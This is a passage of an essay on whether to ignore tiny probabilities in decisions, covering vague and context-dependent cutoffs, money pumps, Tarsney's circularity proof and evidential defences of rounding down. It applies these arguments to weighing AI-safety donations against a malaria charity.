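One reply is that the cutoff is vague. *In Defense of Timidity* takes up Martin Peterson's argument about small and big cities. A small city doesn't become big when one person moves there, and there is no exact population at which it does. "Tiny probability" may be vague in the same way, in which case no particular trade is clearly the first bad one. Beckstead and Thomas concede that this might help.

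Vagueness explains why nobody can find the cutoff, and why it would be silly to insist on 1 in a million rather than 1 in 1.1 million. But the person still has to answer each of the devil's offers, and unless she accepts every trade, she will refuse one that looks almost exactly like the one she has just accepted.

*In Defense of Timidity* offers a more detailed remedy, a range in which the cutoff shifts with the context. The paper compares this with height. Someone six feet tall is tall in most company but short among professional basketball players, while some people are tall or short in any company. Three rules govern how the paper's illustrative cutoff of 1 in a trillion moves within its range of 1 in a billion to 1 in a quadrillion:

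- If an option below the starting cutoff but still within the range has a much higher expected value than one above it, the cutoff can move so that the better option counts.
- If two options have similar payoffs and almost equal probabilities on either side of the cutoff, it can move so that they get the same treatment.
- People should ignore negligible payoffs, so that a likely but trivial benefit doesn't beat a small chance of an important one.

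These rules work well for isolated comparisons. If the raffle machine's odds were close to 1 in a trillion, the first rule would let its owner count the upgrade. The third rule would stop a headache from outweighing extinction when their probabilities are similar. The rules help less with the chain of gambles. If a tenfold gain is large enough for the first rule, the person keeps trading until she reaches the bottom of the range. After trade 34,521, her chance is just above 1 in a quadrillion, and she must refuse the next trade whatever the prize. Making the bottom of the range vague too would bring back the problem of having to stop somewhere.

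If the cutoff depends on the options, the ranking of two charities can also change when a third becomes available, as happened to Shivani with the malaria charity, the AI charity and the mixed one.

Monton himself suggests reducing the weight of a probability gradually as it approaches the cutoff, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends this approach. A simple version subtracts the cutoff from each probability and gives anything below it no weight. This is attractive for modest payoffs, because almost equal probabilities get almost equal weights. But it stops the devil at the same trade as a sharp cutoff does. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, trade 13,808 cuts the weight to about three-eighths of its previous value, and a prize ten times as large still more than makes up for that. Trade 13,809 cuts the weight to zero, so no prize is large enough.

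The essay accepts this. It holds that if a chance is small enough to be worthless, there is nothing wrong with refusing it, however large the prize. This is probably the most honest reply. Intuitions about trade 13,809 are also poor evidence, since nobody has much idea what a life of 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ years would be like. But the raffle machine involves only thousands of people, and it is much harder to believe that its owner should keep the old version.

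A cutoff could also depend on how well people know the probability. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes low objective probabilities from low subjective ones. Anyone can calculate that the chance of twenty tails in a row is about 1 in a million, but the chance that a mugger has magic powers is a guess, so a higher cutoff might be justified for it.

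For AI, this is the most important kind of flexibility. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* considers someone who takes a well-established 0.1% risk seriously but ignores a 5% risk that rests on abstract reasoning and could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. Even the lowest figure for the uncertain risk is five times the well-established one. The survey's objection is that this policy would make people systematically ignore dangers that are hard to study but can still harm them. Estimates of AI catastrophe are closer to the second kind of risk. A new technology offers little direct evidence about its worst effects until after people have begun to use it.

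### Ignoring what is at stake

Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore improbable outcomes become insensitive to how bad those outcomes are. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, a 1 in 2 million chance that one person dies and a 1 in 2 million chance that everyone dies both count as zero, even though the second amounts to 4,000 expected deaths. People using this cutoff also see no improvement when a risk falls from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2 trillion, because both probabilities are below it.

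Barrington also shows that people who agree on a cutoff can still get strange results from it. Boris and Doris are military commanders who each want to test a missile with a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. With a cutoff of 0.3%, Boris has to consider the danger, but Doris may ignore it because each of her two possible disasters has a probability of only 0.2%. This is the familiar problem of dividing up outcomes, but here a better description of one case doesn't remove it, because the two cases really are different.

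Defenders of cutoffs can answer, in the spirit of *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, that a cutoff is supposed to ignore the stakes. If large enough stakes could override it, the mugger would just raise them. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in a million for one death and falls in proportion to the number of deaths. For 8 billion deaths it is 1 in 8 × 10¹⁵, which seems suitably cautious. But for a threat to 10¹⁰⁰ people it is 1 in 10¹⁰⁶, which is so low that the cutoff no longer lets us ignore the mugger.

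One compromise is to lower the cutoff as the stakes rise, but only to some minimum, which is roughly how the range in *In Defense of Timidity* works. This treats extinction differently from a single death and still protects against the mugger, but the minimum is as hard to justify as any other cutoff.

A commenter on *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* suggests limiting how much you stake on a small chance instead of ignoring it. The Kelly formula gives the fraction of your wealth to bet for the fastest long-run growth. If a bet pays k times your stake with probability p, and otherwise you lose the stake, the fraction is p − (1 − p)/k. You never bet more than a fraction p of your wealth, however large k is, so a mugger with a 1 in a trillion chance of keeping his word gets at most a trillionth of your wealth. Unlike a cutoff, this rule distinguishes a small sacrifice from a large one. But another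 commenter points out that it fails against threats. Losing almost everything counts as so bad under the formula that you would pay 90% of your wealth to avoid a 1 in a trillion chance of it, if the loss were close enough to total.

### Deciding about AI without an agreed number

A person who can't tell which cutoff is right might try to average over the possibilities. Suppose Shivani thinks there is a 90% chance that her donation's 1 in 10 billion effect is too small to count and a 10% chance that it counts in full. She could give AI safety a tenth of its ordinary expected value. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes from Greaves and MacAskill an estimate of 10²⁴ future people. With that many lives at stake, the donation is worth

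0.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10²⁴ = 10¹³ lives

compared with two for the malaria charity. Lowering her credence from 10% to 1 in a trillion still leaves 100 lives. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who averages in this way and gives fanaticism any credence at all must act like a fanatic. A donor who wants a cutoff to make a practical difference therefore has to handle her doubts in another way, perhaps by acting on the view she finds most plausible.

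Often, though, the exact cutoff makes no difference. The experts' and superforecasters' median estimates of AI catastrophe this century are all far above 1 in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* also considers 1 in 100,000, the estimated reduction in risk from spending $1 billion, implausibly high for a cutoff, but it accepts ignoring a researcher whose work lowers the risk by 1 in 10²⁰.

For estimates inside the gap, a cutoff matters only if expected value would otherwise recommend the action. If Shivani counts only the 8 billion people alive today, a 1 in 10 billion reduction in the chance of extinction is worth 0.8 lives. The malaria charity saves two, so she should choose it with or without a cutoff. If the risk is 5% and her donation lowers it by 1 in 200 million, the same calculation gives 40 lives, and her choice depends on whether her cutoff is above or below 1 in 200 million.

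A career that lowers the risk by 1 in 4 million is worth 2,000 lives by the same measure. The forty years it would take are an ordinary reason to turn it down, and other people can weigh them against those 2,000 lives. But someone who turns it down because the chance is too small is claiming that the 2,000 lives count for nothing. She should then be equally willing to ignore a 1 in 4 million risk of extinction that she could remove in an afternoon.

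## Is rounding down a rule of ideal rationality or a shortcut for limited reasoners?

Rounding down is easier to defend as a shortcut than as a rule of ideal rationality. If it were a rule, even a perfect reasoner, who knew every probability exactly and could calculate without effort, should ignore the smallest ones. On the shortcut view, a perfect reasoner would count them all, but people may ignore some because they can't estimate them well or don't have time to consider them. The difference matters for AI because people should drop a shortcut when a lot is at stake and thinking harder would give them a better answer.

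### Why a perfect reasoner might ignore small chances

Rethink Priorities compares a certain gain of 990 with a gamble that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying a million and otherwise loses 10. The gamble's expected value is

0.001 × 1,000,000 − 0.999 × 10 = 990.01

A gamble can be slightly better on average even though someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose. Monton gives this kind of reason for ignoring small chances, arguing that people live only once.

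This is a reason to care about what will probably happen, but a cutoff captures it poorly. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, the 1 in 1,000 chance still counts in full, so the gamble still ranks higher.

### Choices below the cutoff

Naive Discounting violates dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that can't turn out worse and might turn out better, because it ranks a tiny chance of saving a life no higher than no chance at all. A similar problem arises when both options have a tiny chance of success. Suppose your cutoff is 1 in 100 million, and you can choose one of two free missile launchers to fire at an approaching asteroid. One has a 1 in a billion chance of stopping it, and the other has a 1 in 2 billion chance. You should obviously take the first, but if you round both chances down to zero, you have no reason to prefer it.

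The usual reply is to let ignored outcomes break ties. Monton suggests checking whether one option dominates the other. Kosonen also considers ranking tied options by their ordinary expected value, which favours the better launcher. Rethink Priorities asks why tiny probabilities that are good enough for choosing between launchers aren't good enough for choosing between a launcher and doing nothing.

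Tie-breaking also helps only when two options tie exactly, which is rare. Suppose that two health programmes each have a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people. The first also has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving all 8 billion people from a plague, while the second has the same small chance of saving one person. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, the programmes tie, and the tie-breaker favours the first. But if the first programme's 50% chance falls by one in a trillion, they no longer tie and the cutoff rule favours the second. It does so even though the fall reduces the expected number of lives saved by only a billionth of a life, while the protection against plague would save 800 lives in expectation.

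Kosonen shows that anyone who ignores improbable outcomes must either violate dominance or accept reversals like this one. These reversals violate Continuity, one of the four axioms that together imply expected utility theory.

### Paying for nothing

Decision theorists often test a set of preferences by asking whether it would lead someone to pay for nothing. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

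Kosonen describes a money pump that works on people with a cutoff because they violate Independence, another of the four axioms. Independence requires that if you prefer one prize to another, you also prefer any given chance of the first to the same chance of the second.

To see how the pump works, suppose that Anna is raising money for a charity that can use any amount equally well. Her cutoff is 1 in a million. She holds a ticket that pays the charity $100,000 if a certain event happens, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A dealer tells her that he will make up to two offers:

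1. Now, for $10, he will lock the ticket so that she can't exchange it later.
2. If she doesn't lock it and the event happens, he will offer to swap the $100,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 billion.

Anna expects she would accept the second offer, because it has an expected value of $1 million and its 1 in 10,000 chance is above her cutoff. Leaving the ticket unlocked therefore gives her a 1 in 10 million chance (1/1,000 × 1/10,000) of $10 billion, which she values at nothing because it is below her cutoff. The locked ticket is worth $90 after the $10 fee, so she pays to lock it.

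Anna has wasted $10, because she could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both offers. Someone without a cutoff would value the unlocked ticket at $1,000 and refuse to pay the fee. Tail Discounting doesn't help her, because it also removes the 1 in 10 million chance of $10 billion.

One reply is that Anna should make a plan and keep to it, a policy called resolute choice. She decides at the start to refuse the second offer, leaves the ticket unlocked and saves her $10. If the event happens, she has to turn down a gamble that she would normally take, which seems tolerable.

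Kosonen argues that being resolute has intolerable results when the unlikely outcome is a disaster. Suppose there is a 2 in a million chance that Anna will face a gamble with a 49% chance of killing a million people and a 51% chance of earning the charity a dollar. If she never faces the gamble, the charity gets the dollar anyway. If she does face it, she can cancel it, but then the charity gets nothing. Beforehand, the chance of the deaths is 0.98 in a million, just below her cutoff, so she ranks going ahead with the gamble as the best plan. A resolute Anna would have to carry out that plan when the gamble came up, risking a million lives at almost even odds for a dollar.

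She could instead judge each offer without thinking about later ones. That would protect her from the first dealer, but Kosonen shows that another dealer could exploit her by giving her the long shot first. She would pay to swap it for the chance of $100,000, and if the event happened, she would swap back.

Few people will ever meet such a dealer. People who maximise expected value can also lose their money, to Pascal's mugger, but they get a tiny chance of a reward in return, while Anna gets nothing. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that the problem with Independence undermines the case for rounding down. The objection is much weaker against rounding down as a shortcut, because if Anna uses her cutoff only to save effort, she can set it aside once she sees what the dealer is doing.

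### Small changes in large risks

Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that gambles made up entirely of improbable outcomes create a dilemma for people who round down. On this argument, any procedure for deciding when improbable outcomes are safe to ignore will either give verdicts as fanatical as those of expected value or produce circular preferences.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, reaches a similar result by asking what people who dislike fanaticism object to. In most practical cases, no outcome has a tiny probability. A voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning, which one vote raises very slightly. Human extinction may also have a substantial probability that a donation barely changes. Since Tail Discounting doesn't ignore such small changes in probability, it can favour making one over a large and certain benefit, just as expected value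 does.

Avoiding this requires a stronger principle that some sure improvement is better than any sufficiently small shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however far apart the outcomes are. Tarsney proves that this principle leads to circular preferences. His proof works for any number of equally likely cases, but three are enough to show the pattern. The numbers are extra days of happy life.

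| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds a day in every case and then takes away four days in one case. Together, the three trades guarantee the loss of a day.

Nobody would ignore a 1 in 3 chance of losing four days. But suppose there are a million equally likely cases, and a person starts with 1,000,001 extra days. Each trade adds a day but brings a 1 in a million chance of losing 1,000,001 days, or more than 2,700 years, with the loss falling in a different case each time. If she thinks a sure extra day outweighs any probability shift of 1 in a million, she must accept every trade. After a million trades, she has exactly one day less than she started with. She therefore prefers the first position to the last, even though she prefers each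 position to the one before it.

Besides ruling out circular preferences, Tarsney assumes only that every outcome can be improved and that a guaranteed better outcome beats a guaranteed worse one. He considers the ban on circular preferences the easiest of these assumptions to reject, though still very plausible. He also concedes that the circles can be extremely long. If someone ignores only probability shifts below 1 in 10¹⁵, a circle takes at least 10¹⁵ trades, or about 32 million years at one trade per second. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, it could take less than twelve days at the same rate.

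Tarsney describes a kind of rounding down that satisfies the stronger principle. Quantile discounting orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the options position by position. An option that is better at nearly every position ranks higher, no matter how much worse it is at the few others. Under this rule, Shivani could choose the malaria charity over AI safety no matter how likely an AI catastrophe was, but she would have to accept circular preferences.

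Tarsney suggests that people may have no settled preference between a sure gain and a tiny shift in probability, so he doesn't conclude that everyone must be a fanatic. Without a settled preference, a person who is offered the million trades could accept them one at a time, treating each choice as a commitment, and refuse only the last, because it would leave her worse off than at the start. Tarsney thinks such extreme caution might be unreasonable but isn't obviously irrational. Shivani could therefore choose the malaria charity, but she couldn't claim that rationality required it.

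### What the evidence can distinguish

The arguments so far assume that people know the probabilities. Rethink Priorities defends rounding down for cases where they don't. On a fair American roulette wheel, the chance of red is 18/38, or about 47%. In an unfamiliar casino, you might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that it always lands on black. Your probability for red is then half of 47%, or about 24%, which partly reflects your ignorance of the wheel. Any probability you give to an AI catastrophe also partly reflects your ignorance.

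Evidence lets us distinguish between probabilities only up to a point. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Rethink Priorities argues that if your evidence can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, you may sometimes treat them as the same.

Monton makes a related point about Pascal's mugging. Suppose you think there is a 1 in a billion chance that a mugger will pay you $1 billion if you hand over your wallet. If you keep it, a second mugger might offer you $2 billion. Whether you should pay the first mugger could depend on whether your chance of getting the $2 billion is above or below 1 in 2 billion, and nobody can judge that. There are countless other remote possibilities, and Monton thinks the best response is to ignore them all.

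This defence can answer the main objections to a cutoff. The cutoff is less arbitrary because it depends on how precise the evidence is. The principles of rational choice also don't change at the cutoff. Expected value may still be the right standard, but people can't apply it reliably to such small probabilities. If you have to choose between two missile launchers, you can stop rounding down for that decision and use whatever you know about them.

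The objection that rounding down ignores important outcomes is harder to answer. Suppose your best estimate is that a missile has a 1 in a billion chance of stopping the asteroid, but any chance from zero to 1 in 900 million is consistent with your evidence. Treating the chance as zero seems reckless. Rethink Priorities replies that you may act on any probability in the range, and that here you should choose a high one, because losing the Earth is much worse than wasting a missile. But the missile might also be stolen and used to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. If either choice could be a serious mistake, you can't choose between them by being cautious, and rounding down is more reasonable.

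This approach could also permit too much. If you always give some credence to a theory on which an event is impossible, zero is always in your range, and you could ignore anything. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this problem. Its defence therefore needs a limit on when people may pick zero, and the most promising limit seems to be one based on how bad it would be to be wrong.

### When the error is larger than the estimate

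If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the standard estimate is that Shivani's $10,000 lowers it by 5 in a billion. That would save an expected 40 present lives, compared with two if she gave the money to the malaria charity.

Now suppose that the estimate has a typical error of 25 in a billion, five times its own size. Being off by that much in either direction would put the true effect anywhere between raising the risk by 20 in a billion and lowering it by 30 in a billion. Suppose too that donations like hers typically change the risk by about 5 in a billion, but are as likely to raise it as to lower it. A standard statistical correction, which assumes that both spreads follow a bell curve, multiplies the estimate by

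5² ÷ (5² + 25²) = 1/26

The corrected value is about 1.5 lives, so Shivani should choose the malaria charity. Rounding her effect down to zero would have led to the same choice with much less work.

The answer depends heavily on what she assumes about similar donations. If they lower the risk by just 1 in a billion on average, the corrected estimate is about 1.15 in a billion. That is worth nine lives, which makes AI safety the better choice again. It is also easily the better choice if she counts the 10²⁴ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, because dividing so large a benefit by 26 makes little difference. Rounding down would then give the wrong answer by the standard of expected value.

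Noise misleads people more when they choose among many estimates. Suppose a hundred projects each lower the risk by 5 in a billion, and each estimate has a typical error of 25 in a billion. The highest estimate will be about 68 in a billion on average, nearly fourteen times the true value. A donor who chooses the project with the highest estimate will mostly be selecting for error. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

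A cutoff based only on size can make this worse. With a cutoff of 50 in a billion, the donor would ignore a project with an accurate estimate of 5 in a billion and fund one with an inflated estimate of 68. Rounding down helps against noise only if people also consider how good the evidence is. A perfect reasoner would shrink estimates more when the evidence for them is weaker, and rounding to zero is a crude substitute for that.

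### Improbable or outlandish

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes a rule for fully rational decisions that depends on more than how small a probability is. He compares two offers. In one, a man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord asks for the same money and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if both offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second.

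His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits our understanding of the world, while we would have to abandon that understanding if the spell worked. People may therefore ignore an outcome that could happen only if some theory they scarcely believe were true, but they shouldn't ignore one merely because their favourite theory rules it out. Suppose you have built a device in your garage that might destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is right, and would do nothing if a rival theory is right. If you think the theories are equally likely, you shouldn't switch it on.

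By this test, AI catastrophe isn't outlandish for anyone who gives substantial credence to the view that advanced AI could escape human control. A donation's tiny chance of preventing it isn't outlandish either, since the donation would work by ordinary means, such as paying a researcher. Shivani can therefore use the test to refuse the mugger, but not to avoid considering AI safety. However, Kaczmarek doesn't say exactly how low a credence must be to meet the "scarcely believe" standard. Someone who gives a combined credence of one in a million to all the theories on which AI could kill everyone might call the catastrophe outlandish.

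### Using the shortcut for AI

How much thought a small probability deserves depends on the stakes. At HSE's value of £1.65 million per death prevented, removing a one in a billion risk of a single death is worth about a sixth of a penny, so it isn't worth a minute's thought. Removing the same risk of killing all 8 billion people is worth about £13 million, so a study with a 1 in 100 chance of finding a way to remove it is worth up to £130,000. Pascal's mugger can't exploit this reasoning just by naming higher stakes, because no amount of study is likely to reveal much more about his magic powers.

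A forecast of a 1% chance of AI catastrophe is a poor candidate for rounding down to zero, because the stakes are as high as they can be and more work can improve the estimate. Forecasters still disagree widely, but even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The 1 in 10 billion effect of a donation looks much more suitable for rounding down. Nobody has measured it, it depends on a guess about what $1 billion would achieve, and even its direction is uncertain. Rethink Priorities warns against counting the chance that a project averts an AI catastrophe while ignoring the chance that it hastens one. It also advises being especially careful when an action's high expected value comes from ignorance about extreme outcomes rather than specific evidence. On this view, the shortcut is meant for small estimates of one's own effect, even if the catastrophe itself is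 fairly likely.

The weakness of this view is that a small probability, such as the chance of winning a lottery, isn't necessarily uncertain. Shivani's figure is small mainly because Kosonen divided the effect of $1 billion by 100,000. If the estimate for $1 billion is right to within a factor of ten, and small gifts have a proportional effect, then her figure is right to within a factor of ten too. If her figure is too speculative to use, a foundation with $1 billion to spend has the same reason to distrust its estimate of 1 in 100,000, though that is much larger.

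The foundation can do more to reduce its ignorance, though. It could spend $10 million, 1% of its budget, to find out which projects work and whether any do harm. A few weeks of research would use up Shivani's whole $10,000, so she has a better excuse for a shortcut. But if the foundation publishes its findings, she can read them for free.
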